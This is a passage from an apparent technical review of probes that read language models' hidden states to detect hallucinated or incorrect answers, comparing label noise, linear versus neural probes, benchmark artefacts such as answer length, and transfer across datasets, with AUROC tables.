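Suppose an invented entity has four tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the token term adds 2.30 + 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 6.32 to the loss, mostly because the three harmless tokens have low scores. The entity term adds only 0.11 because one token has a high score. For a real entity, the entity term is small only if every token has a low score. Training starts with ω = 0, so that the probe gets feedback on every token, and gradually raises ω to 1.

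Obeso and colleagues also trained a version with adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the model's layers. Training the adapters changes the model and can reshape its hidden states to make errors easier to detect. The table gives the AUROC of each method on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test data | Linear probe | Probe with adapters | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.867 | 0.905 | 0.714 |
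| HealthBench (medical, not in training) | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.604 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.948 | 0.983 | 0.810 |
| MATH (not in training) | 0.864 | 0.875 | 0.793 |

The trivia scores overstate how well the probe works because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or in none, which removed the borderline cases.

Adapters can also damage the model. With the default settings, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 70.9% to 67.4%, and a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 34% of the time. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities raised these figures to 71.2% and 53%. With the penalty, the AUROC was 0.890, still well above the linear probe's 0.854. An overseer who wants to audit a model without changing it still has to use the linear probe.

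Linear probes trained on long answers transferred to short answers better than the reverse. When tested on short answers, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 of those trained on short answers. When tested on long answers, probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind those trained on long answers, however much short-answer data they were given. A developer whose assistant writes long answers therefore can't avoid the expensive long-answer labels by training on short trivia answers instead.

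Probes with adapters that were trained only on one model's answers also worked when that model read answers written by another model. Their AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of their score on the first model's own answers. Labeled answers from one model can therefore help train a probe for another, which spreads the cost of annotation. But if a model can spot an invented date in text it didn't write, the probe is probably responding partly to how plausible the text looks, and not only to the writing model's uncertainty.

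### What wrong labels do to the score

Mistakes in the labels affect both training and measurement. Let α be the share of entities labeled invented that are really sound, and β the share labeled sound that are really invented. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) describes noisy labels as this kind of mixture. If the mistakes are unrelated to the probe's score, it follows that

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

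Label noise of this kind pulls the measured score towards 0.5. If α and β were both 0.16, as the 84% agreement might suggest, even a perfect probe would score 0.84. The linear probe scored 0.867 and the probe with adapters scored 0.905, so something in that calculation must be wrong.

The labels may be better than they looked. With a sample of 50, an agreement of 84% is compatible with a true rate from about 71% to 92%. If α and β were both 0.08, the linear probe's true AUROC would be about 0.94.

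The probe and the annotating model may also make some of the same mistakes. In the planted-error test, every wrong label on a marked entity was a case where the annotating model labeled a correct entity as invented. That can easily happen when a detail is true but so obscure that a web search doesn't confirm it. If the probe also gives obscure details high scores, the evaluation counts those shared mistakes as successes, and the measured AUROC may be too high. Obeso and colleagues relabeled 224 answers with a stronger Claude model and found that the AUROC rose by only about 0.01, but two models from the same family could make the same mistakes. The best check is to have people label a random sample of the test set and score the probe on those labels.

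The annotation also never marked 175 of the planted errors as entities, and the evaluation leaves out any error that isn't marked. The linear probe's 65% catch rate therefore covers only the invented items that the annotation found. If the annotation misses real errors at the same rate, and the probe caught none of those, the probe's true catch rate would be about 52%.

Random label mistakes do less harm in training. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) cites a proof by Menon and colleagues that optimising AUROC on randomly corrupted labels leads to the same best ranking as optimising it on clean ones. With enough data, a probe can therefore be more accurate than its labels. Systematic mistakes don't average out, so if the annotation regularly labels obscure facts as invented, the probe will learn to flag obscure facts.

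### Is one direction enough?

A linear probe reads a single direction, w, in the space of hidden states. Researchers disagree about whether a small neural network can find useful information that a well-chosen direction misses.

Lee and colleagues argue for using a single direction, based on results from three models and three datasets. The simplest choice, δ, is the average hidden state of wrong answers minus that of right ones, and gave a mean AUROC of 0.834. A better choice is Σ⁻¹δ, where the matrix Σ describes how the entries of the hidden state vary together among answers with the same label. This gives less weight to directions with a lot of unrelated variation. But for about 4,000 entries, Σ has around 8 million distinct numbers, too many to estimate well from a few thousand examples. Pulling the estimate towards a simpler matrix, a method called shrinkage, raised the AUROC to 0.920.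 An ordinary linear probe with a strong penalty reached 0.952, and a small neural network differed from it by at most 0.002 in every setting.

These results support using a linear probe, but they don't support the idea that the difference between averages (δ) is the whole signal, because δ alone fell 0.118 short. Lee and colleagues report that detection dropped to chance when they removed δ from the hidden states. This is little evidence about non-linear information, because removing δ leaves almost nothing for a linear probe to detect. All of these experiments used ready-made answers, and the best direction for those may not carry over to answers the model generates itself.

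Other comparisons found little benefit from small networks. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), linear and network probes scored within 0.01 of each other for all 12 combinations of model and dataset. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, networks rarely helped. For Mistral on mixed Hindi and English prompts, the network scored 0.699 and the linear probe 0.893. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) found almost no gain, but notes that its 565 examples may have been too few to reveal non-linear structure.

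Bhandari and colleagues had far more data, between 643,000 and 1.2 million training examples per model, all from the models' own answers. Their small networks scored 0.05 to 0.10 higher than the best linear probe on trivia. On Qwen2.5-3B, for example, the network scored 0.732 and the linear probe 0.632. Shrinkage made almost no difference, so a poor estimate of Σ doesn't explain the gap.

The task may explain part of the small network's advantage over a linear probe. To remove surface cues, the word "True" or "False" follows each answer, and the probe learns to predict whether that word is accurate. A linear probe can add evidence about the word to evidence about the answer, but no such sum is high for both accurate combinations (a correct answer with "True" and a wrong answer with "False") and low for both inaccurate ones. The linear probe can succeed only if the model's own layers have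 already combined the two. A small network can combine them itself, so it would have an advantage even if the model's representation of correctness were perfectly linear.

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, used the annotations from Obeso and colleagues and didn't add such a word. Their network scored individual tokens in long factual answers and reached an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.902 for a linear probe. At a 10% false-alarm rate, though, it caught 70% of invented tokens, compared with 69% for the linear probe. The linear probe had the higher AUROC on medical answers. Their results table gives identical figures for AUROC and accuracy in every row, which suggests an error in at least one of those columns.

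To settle the question, researchers would need to train linear and network probes on a model's own answers, using right-or-wrong labels and the same layer and token. They would need to tune both equally and keep related questions in the same data split, since leaks can favour the more flexible probe. They could then increase the training data from a few thousand answers to several hundred thousand. If the network begins to outperform the linear probe as the data grows, and still does so on a new dataset, the hidden states contain useful information that a single direction does not capture. A developer with a few thousand labels should start with a linear probe and a strong penalty on its weights.

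### Probes on models that judge other models

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better, and an overseer may want to know which of the model's verdicts to trust. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to estimate the probability that a verdict is correct. They used 4,000 verdicts per judge, half on questions with a right answer and half on human preferences. The probes read the judge's middle-layer activations at the last token of its output.

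Their main aim was calibration, so they trained the probe on the Brier score directly:

L = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²,

where y is 1 if the verdict is correct. They used no sigmoid and simply cut off scores below 0 or above 1. The table shows the calibration error for a judge based on Llama 70B, where zero is ideal. "Repeated verdicts" means asking the judge ten times and using the share of votes for the most common verdict as its confidence.

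| Test data | Probe | Stated confidence | Repeated verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions like those in training, with right answers | 0.025 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| JudgeBench (new and difficult) | 0.077 | 0.145 | 0.224 |
| RewardBench (new and easier) | 0.067 | 0.045 | 0.041 |

The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the probe was trained on 4,000 labelled verdicts and the other methods had none. A fairer test would use the same labels to recalibrate the stated confidence.

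On RewardBench, where this judge was right 89% of the time, the probe was too cautious. Radharapu and colleagues argue that stated confidence does well there mainly because an overconfident judge looks well calibrated when it is nearly always right. They see caution as an advantage where mistakes have serious consequences. But the probe's estimates evidently depend on how hard the training questions were, so a developer would need to recalibrate the probe for a much easier or harder workload.

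The choice of loss involved a similar trade-off. In a separate comparison on the same judge, the Brier loss gave a calibration error of 0.037 on questions with right answers, compared with 0.150 for cross-entropy. On RewardBench, cross-entropy had the lower error, at 0.065 compared with 0.120 for the Brier loss.

The probes' good calibration did not mean they were good at ranking correct verdicts above incorrect ones. On JudgeBench, their AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges, though they still had the highest AUROC of the methods tested for five of the judges. The lowest score was for a judge based on Llama 8B, which was right 55% of the time. A constant forecast of 55% would have been perfectly calibrated for that judge but useless for ranking its verdicts.

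## Ruling out surface cues and benchmark artefacts

A probe can score well on questions it has never seen and still detect nothing about the model's uncertainty. If the wrong answers in a dataset are usually longer than the right ones, a probe can tell them apart fairly well by length alone. Hidden states carry information about length, wording and format, and training the probe favours whichever features best separate the labels. A probe that relies on such a cue stops working once the model's wrong answers no longer share it.

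### Where the cues come from

Some cues come from how people or models wrote a benchmark's wrong answers. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examines 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about financial filings. In each pair, one answer is faithful to the source and the other is hallucinated, meaning that it is false or that the source doesn't support it. The hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0, so a rule that flags long answers would do well without access to any model.

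The labelling method can itself make answer length a cue. Many studies mark an answer wrong if it shares too little wording with a reference answer, which penalises long correct answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that one detector's AUROC on Mistral-7B's answers to search questions fell from 0.925 to 0.678 when a language model judged the answers instead. That detector measures how many dimensions a model's internal representations spread over. Simple measures of answer length did as well as semantic entropy or better.

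Mixing tasks with different error rates creates another shortcut. RAGTruth is a dataset of responses that six language models wrote from supplied documents. Human annotators marked the words that the documents don't support. The models answered questions, summarised news and described businesses from structured data, and they made far more errors on the business descriptions. For Llama-2-7B, 86% of the descriptions contained unsupported text, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries.

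*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares published detectors with a rule that flags every business description as hallucinated and nothing else. On Llama-2-7B's responses, the rule had an AUROC of 0.712, and the detectors scored 0.704 to 0.746. One of those detectors scored 0.732 on all three tasks together but only 0.395, 0.577 and 0.636 on each separately. A linear probe could also identify the business descriptions perfectly from the model's hidden states, so a probe trained on all three tasks can easily learn to recognise the task instead of the errors.

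### Shuffled labels

The simplest check is a permutation test. The developer keeps the probe's scores on the test set, shuffles the right-or-wrong labels at random and recomputes the AUROC. After 1,000 shuffles,

p = (1 + number of shuffles that match or beat the real AUROC) / 1,001.

Bhandari and colleagues counted a result as significant only if p was at most 0.001, meaning that no shuffle matched the real score. With thousands of test examples, even a weak probe can meet this threshold, and one of theirs did with an AUROC of 0.558.

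A developer can also shuffle the training labels, refit the probe and choose the best layer again. This shows how high a score the whole procedure can produce by luck.

Neither version rules out surface cues, because shuffling breaks the link between labels and length as well as the link between labels and uncertainty. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports a method with an AUROC of 1.00 on one benchmark. The method's average AUROC after shuffling was 0.50, as expected by chance, but the paper still classifies the perfect score as an artefact.

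### Control tasks

A flexible probe may do well by memorising, rather than because the hidden states make the answer easy to read. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Its probes labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

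A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on real parts of speech minus its accuracy on random tags. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's high accuracy on real parts of speech is weaker evidence about the hidden states, because the network learned the random tags almost as well.

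The closest equivalent for an uncertainty probe would give each question a random label. But if the developer has split the data by question, no test question appears in training, and every probe will score about 0.5 on this control. A more useful control targets something that recurs across questions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes whose labels depend partly on where in a chain of reasoning a hidden state comes from. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn which positions have high success rates, but not what distinguishes states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another.

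The developer of an uncertainty probe could train a control probe on labels shuffled within each task, or within bands of answer length. If the real probe barely outperforms the control, it is mostly detecting the task or the answer length.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that Hewitt and Liang's control task may be trivial and unlike real language, because the best possible way to solve it is pure memorisation. Selectivity depends heavily on the choice of control, and a high value rules out only the shortcut that the control was designed to catch.

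### Untrained probes and untrained models

A probe with random weights should score 0.5 on average, because flipping the sign of all its weights turns a score of 0.6 into 0.4. The spread of scores is more informative. If many random probes score near 0.7 or 0.3, right and wrong answers differ in something that almost any probe of the hidden states can detect, and length is an obvious candidate.

A stronger version trains the probe normally, but on hidden states from a language model with random weights. Hewitt and Liang mention such random representations as an existing baseline that complements control tasks. These states still depend on which tokens the text contains and how many, but the model has learned no facts. If a probe does nearly as well on them, its score on the trained model is poor evidence that it detects anything the model learned.

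### A classifier that sees only the text

The most direct check is to train a classifier on the text alone, with the same labels and the same split. The first version should use simple features such as length, and later versions should add words and phrases. If the probe doesn't beat this classifier, the developer has no evidence that reading hidden states helps. The probe may still use different cues, but an overseer could rank outputs equally well without access to the model. Long reasoning traces give a text classifier many more cues to use. Output confidence needs a separate control because it isn't visible in the text.

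The developer can also compare answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides answers into four equal groups by length and reports that its detector's AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in each group. Length therefore can't account for most of the score. The AUROC was 0.865 among the longest tenth of answers, but there were only 31 of them.

### What an AUROC of 0.997 on HaluEval proves

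HaluEval pairs each question with a correct answer and a plausible wrong answer written by a language model. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.997 or 0.998 on HaluEval for all three models tested.

Each of those models read a passage with background knowledge, the question and one answer it hadn't written, and the probe used the hidden state at the answer's last token. The experiment used 400 items, about 80 for testing. The split balanced right and wrong answers, but the paper doesn't mention keeping both answers to a question in the same set, and it has no text-only baseline.

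Another of the paper's results suggests that the labels are easy to predict from the text. The paper also measures how evenly the last token's attention spreads over the earlier tokens. In the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, this measure alone predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941. The paper's explanation is that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. Answer length may also contribute, because attention can spread further when there are more tokens.

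Hussain and Kantarcioglu reached 0.98 on HaluEval without using hidden states. They represented each text by its word counts, with more weight on rare words, and measured its similarity to the reference answer. An overseer couldn't use this as a detector, because it requires the correct answer. But in their version of HaluEval, the prompt contained both the correct and the wrong answer, so the model could have made the same comparison. In the experiment with an AUROC of 0.997, the prompt contained only one candidate answer, but the model could still compare it with the passage.

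The figure of 0.997 therefore shows that a probe can use these models' hidden states to separate HaluEval's ready-made right answers from its ready-made wrong ones when a passage is supplied. The probe may be detecting truth, agreement with the passage or the style of the invented answers, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these. It also doesn't show that the probe would catch errors in the models' own answers.

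Probe scores on HaluEval depend heavily on how researchers use the dataset. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested a probe called DRIFT, which averages the hidden states over an answer at each of four layers and feeds the differences between layers to a linear classifier. It scored 0.96 on the ready-made answers but only 0.62 when the language model wrote its own answers to HaluEval questions. A linear probe on a single layer, similar to the one that reached 0.997, scored only 0.54 in their version with both answers in the prompt. A reported AUROC on HaluEval means little unless the paper explains who wrote the answers and what the prompt contained.

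### Twenty-two methods on six datasets

HaluEval was one of six datasets on which Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared 22 detection methods, using 12 models with 3.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Llama-3.3-70B was the only model they tested with all 22 methods. They tested the other 11 with a few methods on two of the datasets.

Four of the six datasets had ready-made answers in the prompt. The researchers treated the other two, HaluBench and RAGTruth, as tests on freely written responses. The table shows some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

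| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity to the reference answer | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Linear probe on one layer | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Token probabilities | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Two other methods scored 1.00 on both HaluEval and a medical dataset, but one works only with paired answers and the other takes a reading that already contains the answer text. Most of the remaining methods scored close to chance on most datasets, with or without the artefact.

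The supervised probes did best on HaluBench. DRIFT and the single-layer probe both averaged about 0.88 across the 12 models, and on Llama-3.3-70B they beat text similarity by 0.14. This is decent evidence that they detect more than word overlap. But text similarity still scored 0.77, well above chance, so HaluBench evidently has surface cues as well, even though a diagram in the paper puts this control at about 0.50 for the two datasets of freely written responses.

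On RAGTruth, the researchers report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 and that none significantly beat chance. But in their results table, a method that measures how much activations vary across ten sampled answers scored 0.78, and PRISM scored 0.39. DRIFT's AUROC on the medical dataset also differs between tables, at 0.55 in one and 0.89 in another. The paper's best evidence is DRIFT's fall from 0.96 to 0.62 on HaluEval, because the method and the source of the questions stayed the same while the answers changed.

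### Why a later study found a strong signal on RAGTruth

A few months later, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, reported AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth. They used the hidden states of a separate observer model instead of those of the models that wrote the responses. The observer processed the documents, the question and the finished response in a single pass, without generating any text. They averaged its hidden states over the response at a middle layer, reduced the average to 512 numbers and trained a linear probe to predict whether the response contained anything unsupported. Four observers gave similar results.

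The researchers checked for several surface cues, including response length, which alone had an AUROC of 0.664. When they compared only responses of similar length, their best probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881. Its AUROC averaged 0.859 when calculated separately for each of the three tasks, so differences between tasks inflated the 0.894 figure by about 0.035. The same observers did much worse when asked directly whether a response contained anything unsupported (AUROC 0.418 to 0.728), though the researchers tried only one prompt.

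The table compares three experiments on this dataset, including a linear probe that Dubanowska and colleagues trained on Llama-2-7B.

| | Hussain and Kantarcioglu (DRIFT) | Dubanowska and colleagues | Rathmayr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training responses | about 400 | about 2,500, if they used one model's full share | 15,090 |
| Hidden states | average over the response, four later layers | last token, one layer | average over the response, one middle layer |
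| AUROC, tasks mixed | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.88 to 0.89 |
| AUROC on separate tasks | not reported | 0.64 to 0.69 | 0.77 to 0.88 |

More training data probably helps. DRIFT has 49,164 inputs for a model of this size, which is far too many to fit reliably on 400 examples. Even with 15,090 responses, Rathmayr and colleagues' probes overfitted when they used the full hidden state with the default penalty on large weights. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data, but test AUROCs were 0.786 to 0.851.

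Averaging over the response also helps. On 5,000 training responses, it beat reading a single token by at least 0.070 for every observer and layer tested. But DRIFT averages over the response too, so averaging can't explain its low score.

Neither difference can easily explain a score as low as 0.47. Length alone scores 0.664 on the full test set, and a rule based on task type scores 0.71 to 0.81, depending on which model wrote the responses. A probe trained on 400 examples should learn such crude cues. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their RAGTruth sample as news and question answering, so it may have left out the business descriptions, which would remove most of the task cue. Length should still have helped on the questions, where it scores 0.712. Their test set was small, but with 100 responses chance would move a score by only about 0.12 in either direction.

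A mismatch between labels and text would explain the result better. RAGTruth's human labels were made for specific responses from six older models, which don't include Llama-3.3-70B. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the dataset as one where the tested model responds freely. If Llama generated new responses and the researchers kept the old labels, the labels would describe different text, and we would expect most methods to score near 0.5. If Llama instead read the original responses, it was also an observer, so using an observer can't explain the higher later scores. The paper's description fits both possibilities.

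The choice of training labels affected probe scores in Rathmayr and colleagues' own experiments. Probes trained on whether answers to other questions were correct, without documents, scored only 0.642 to 0.723 on RAGTruth. Those probes also differed in several other ways, including the layer and the model's numerical precision, so the labels account for only part of the gap.

Researchers could resolve the conflict by training each method once on 400 responses and once on 15,090, all with labels known to match the text, and comparing the methods on the same test responses. Until then, the later result is better supported, because it comes from 2,700 test responses and holds after the checks for length and task.

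The observer's only input, however, is the text that the writing model produced, so a grounding probe is a very good text-only classifier. This makes it useful for auditing closed models, whose hidden states an overseer can't read. Probes on the writing model's own hidden states would need to beat about 0.89 on these responses to show that they add anything. Rathmayr and colleagues didn't test such a probe.

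### Labels that the answer alone cannot predict

Bhandari and colleagues tried to make surface cues useless during training rather than measure them afterwards, so their probes judge an added "True" or "False" rather than the answer itself.

| The model's answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | accurate |
| Correct | False | inaccurate |
| Wrong | True | inaccurate |
| Wrong | False | accurate |

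Every combination appears equally often, so a long wrong answer is as likely to have the label "accurate" as "inaccurate". The answer's length, its phrasing, the question's difficulty and the added word are therefore each useless alone for predicting the label. To beat chance, the probe has to combine the added word with something about the answer.

The researchers trained four-class probes, which are small neural networks, on trivia questions only. They then tested the probes on HaluEval, where the language models wrote their own answers without a supporting passage, and on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. For comparison, they trained probes on right-or-wrong labels, using the hidden state at the end of the answer. Each cell of the table gives the AUROC of the four-class probe first and the right-or-wrong probe second.

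| Model | Trivia | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.759 / 0.769 | 0.745 / 0.654 | 0.653 / 0.541 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.687 / 0.752 | 0.710 / 0.694 | 0.678 / 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.732 / 0.615 | 0.678 / 0.607 | 0.573 / 0.585 |

The right-or-wrong probes did better than the four-class probes on trivia for Gemma and Llama, but the four-class probes did better in five of six cases on the two new datasets. We would expect this pattern if the right-or-wrong probes relied partly on cues specific to the trivia dataset. However, the advantage for Llama is small, and Qwen's right-or-wrong probe was already weak on trivia, so its poor transfer is not good evidence about the labels.

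Transfer to PopQA was the weakest result. Qwen's four-class network scored only 0.573, while the simple difference between class averages scored 0.672. For Gemma, neither the difference between class averages nor logistic regression scored significantly above chance. This is partly because string matching counts requests for clarification as wrong answers. These requests made up 21.7% of Llama's PopQA responses and 15.6% of Qwen's, but at most 1.35% of the trivia responses, so the probes had seen few of them in training.

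The probes also depended on the added word. When the researchers applied them to the end of an ordinary trivia answer, without "True" or "False", Gemma's network still scored 0.703. Llama's network did not significantly beat chance, and for Qwen every type of probe failed. To use such a probe, an overseer would generally have to add the word to each answer and run the model on the result.

The labelling doesn't rule out every shortcut either. Suppose half the answers are wrong, and 80% of the wrong answers are long compared with 20% of the right ones. A network could classify the added word as accurate whenever a long answer is followed by "False" or a short one by "True", and be correct 80% of the time. Length is predictive here only in combination with the added word. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may work this way. Linear probes can't combine the two themselves,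 so their lower trivia scores of 0.610 to 0.711 are harder to attribute to such a shortcut.

The four-class probe also differs from the ordinary probe in both its labels and its position, since it reads the added word and the ordinary one reads the end of the answer. Training a right-or-wrong probe at the added word would isolate the effect of the labels, as the researchers suggest. Scoring the four-class networks separately on short, medium and long answers would show how much they rely on length.

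## Testing the probe on new questions and formats

A good score on a held-out split shows little about how a probe will do in use. If a developer splits a trivia dataset at random, the test questions share their style, topics, prompt and labelling method with the training questions, so the score estimates how the probe would do on more questions from that dataset. People who use an assistant write their own questions, which may differ in style and topic.

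An auditor can make the test harder in steps. For a probe trained on trivia, these could be:

1. New questions from the same dataset, which is the ordinary held-out split.
2. A new dataset of the same kind, such as science questions with short answers. The topics, the wording and the share of wrong answers change, but the task doesn't.
3. A new type of task, such as multiple choice or yes-or-no questions about a passage. Errors may now come from faulty reasoning instead of missing facts, and the whole answer may be a single letter.
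4. Open-ended text, such as a biography several paragraphs long. One response contains many claims, and the probe has to score each of them.

### Early warnings

In an early test, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes on LLaMA-30B and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On ordinary science statements, a topic left out of training, the probes were right 81–83% of the time, depending on the layer. On the negated versions they were right 37–41% of the time, which is worse than guessing and suggests that they partly failed to account for the "not". After the original science statements and some negated statements about companies were added to the training data, accuracy on the negated science statements rose only to 53–60%.

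They also tried the label-free method of Burns and colleagues on pairs of statements and their negations. Its accuracy was 50% to 57%, and it usually found a direction that separated negated sentences from the rest.

Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a developer can only train a probe on statements whose truth nobody disputes. In such a dataset, the true statements are nearly the same as the commonly believed ones, or as the true ones that contain no negation. A probe that detects any of these properties will do well on held-out statements from the same dataset.

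The choice of layer can also cause the negation failure. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for statements about cities. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning they scored the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Layer choice can't be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model and still saw the failure.

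Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested probes that detect a model's errors on ten datasets, including trivia, maths, film reviews and sentences with ambiguous pronouns. Their probes read the token that contains the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B, probing this token instead of the last one raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on maths.

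When Orgad and colleagues applied each probe to the other nine datasets, most AUROCs stayed above 0.5, but the probes rarely beat a baseline of output confidence computed from the answer's tokens. The baseline scored 0.75 on trivia, 0.71 on maths and only 0.53 on one of the pronoun datasets, where a probe trained on that dataset scored 0.92. Probes beat the baseline mainly when the training and test datasets required similar skills, such as recalling facts. They concluded that models have several "skill-specific" signals of truthfulness and no universal one.

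Even these transfer scores overstate how well the probe would work for an overseer. Orgad and colleagues counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 because a reversed signal is still informative, but an overseer wouldn't know to reverse the probe's output. They also used the test dataset to choose which layer and token the probe reads.

### Nineteen signals on seven datasets

Srey and colleagues compared 19 internal signals across all four steps, using five open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Of their seven datasets, three contain short-answer questions, two contain yes-or-no questions, and two contain multiple-choice questions. They took about 1,000 questions from each dataset and used 80% for training. The signals included hidden states, numerical summaries of hidden states, output probabilities, attention patterns and combinations of these. They trained a linear probe on each signal.

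The table gives average AUROCs for four of the signals. The lookback ratio is the share of attention that goes to the prompt rather than to the text already generated. The layer-by-layer probabilities are the ten highest token probabilities that each layer would give if it were the last. Internal variance consists of three numbers. Two measure how much the hidden state changes across layers, and the third is the entropy of the output probabilities. The first column of scores averages all five models, and the others cover only Qwen3-8B, so small differences between columns mean little.

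| Signal | New questions | New dataset, same task type | New task type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Layer-by-layer probabilities | 0.765 | 0.676 | 0.554 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

On new questions from the same dataset, the simple signals were hard to beat. The best of all 19 signals was the hidden state averaged over tokens and layers, which scored 0.828. The hidden-state probes also did well on a new dataset of the same task type, but on a new type of task they lost most of their advantage over guessing.

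With this drop, an overseer would miss many more errors. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and the alarm flags 10% of right answers. It would then catch about half of the errors at an AUROC of 0.82, but only 18% at 0.60. Flagging 10% of answers at random would catch 10% of the errors.

Internal variance transferred much better, perhaps because a probe with only three inputs can't learn much that is specific to one dataset. But two of the three inputs gave erratic results when used alone. One had an AUROC of 0.529 on new questions and 0.661 on new task types, although a signal would normally be expected to do worse on less familiar data. Srey and colleagues explain that a probe with a single input mostly has to learn whether a high value indicates a right or wrong answer, and some training sets lead it to learn this backwards. On Gemma-3-12B,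 the broad pattern was the same but the ranking of the signals changed substantially, so a developer can't simply adopt the signal that transferred best on Qwen.

Small neural networks improved some of the weaker signals but generally did worse than linear probes in transfer tests. Bhandari and colleagues found that neural networks did better in five of six transfer tests with their four-class labels, but they had far more training data than the roughly 800 examples per dataset used here.

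Scores became useful with about 128 to 256 labelled answers, and more labels improved them modestly. The experiment had too few examples to show what several hundred thousand would add.

### Prompts and labels

The instructions given to the model also affected how well the probe worked. Srey and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B to answer multiple-choice questions directly, after one sentence of reasoning, or after reasoning step by step. Reasoning didn't reduce the models' accuracy, but probes generally did worst when the model reasoned for a single sentence. Longer reasoning recovered part of the loss, except for Gemma on a set of maths problems, where reasoning improved both the answers and the probe. Developers who edit an assistant's system prompt to ask for a brief explanation should therefore test the probe again, even if the answers are as good as before.

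To compare labelling methods, the researchers had a person check 100 answers from each short-answer dataset. The table shows how often each automatic method agreed with that person.

| Labelling method | Trivia | Science | Obscure people and things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the reference answer (ROUGE-L) | 85% | 55% | 95% |
| Model trained to compare meaning (AlignScore) | 87% | 60% | 95% |
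| Language model as judge | 98% | 94% | 97% |

Probes trained on the judge's labels had the highest AUROCs. The judge also supplied the labels for scoring the probes, which favours probes trained on its labels, but it agreed closely with the human checker, which suggests that most of the advantage is real. On the science questions, labels based on word overlap were only slightly more accurate than random guessing.

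### Claims from long answers

For the open-ended test, Srey and colleagues had three models write about 500 subjects in nine groups: two sets of biographies, plus artworks, books, cities, events, inventions, landmarks and films. A language model split each text into single factual claims, and another labelled the claims true or false. The team trained some probes using 256 claims from one set of biographies, and others only on the seven short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice benchmarks combined.

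The table gives AUROCs, averaged over groups where a row covers all eight of the others.

| Method | Trained on | Tested on | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | biographies | same set of biographies | 0.782 | 0.741 | 0.661 |
| Hidden-state probe | biographies | other eight groups | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |
| Hidden-state probe | benchmarks | other eight groups | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
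| Internal variance probe | benchmarks | other eight groups | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Entropy of output probabilities | no training | other eight groups | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | no training | other eight groups | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |

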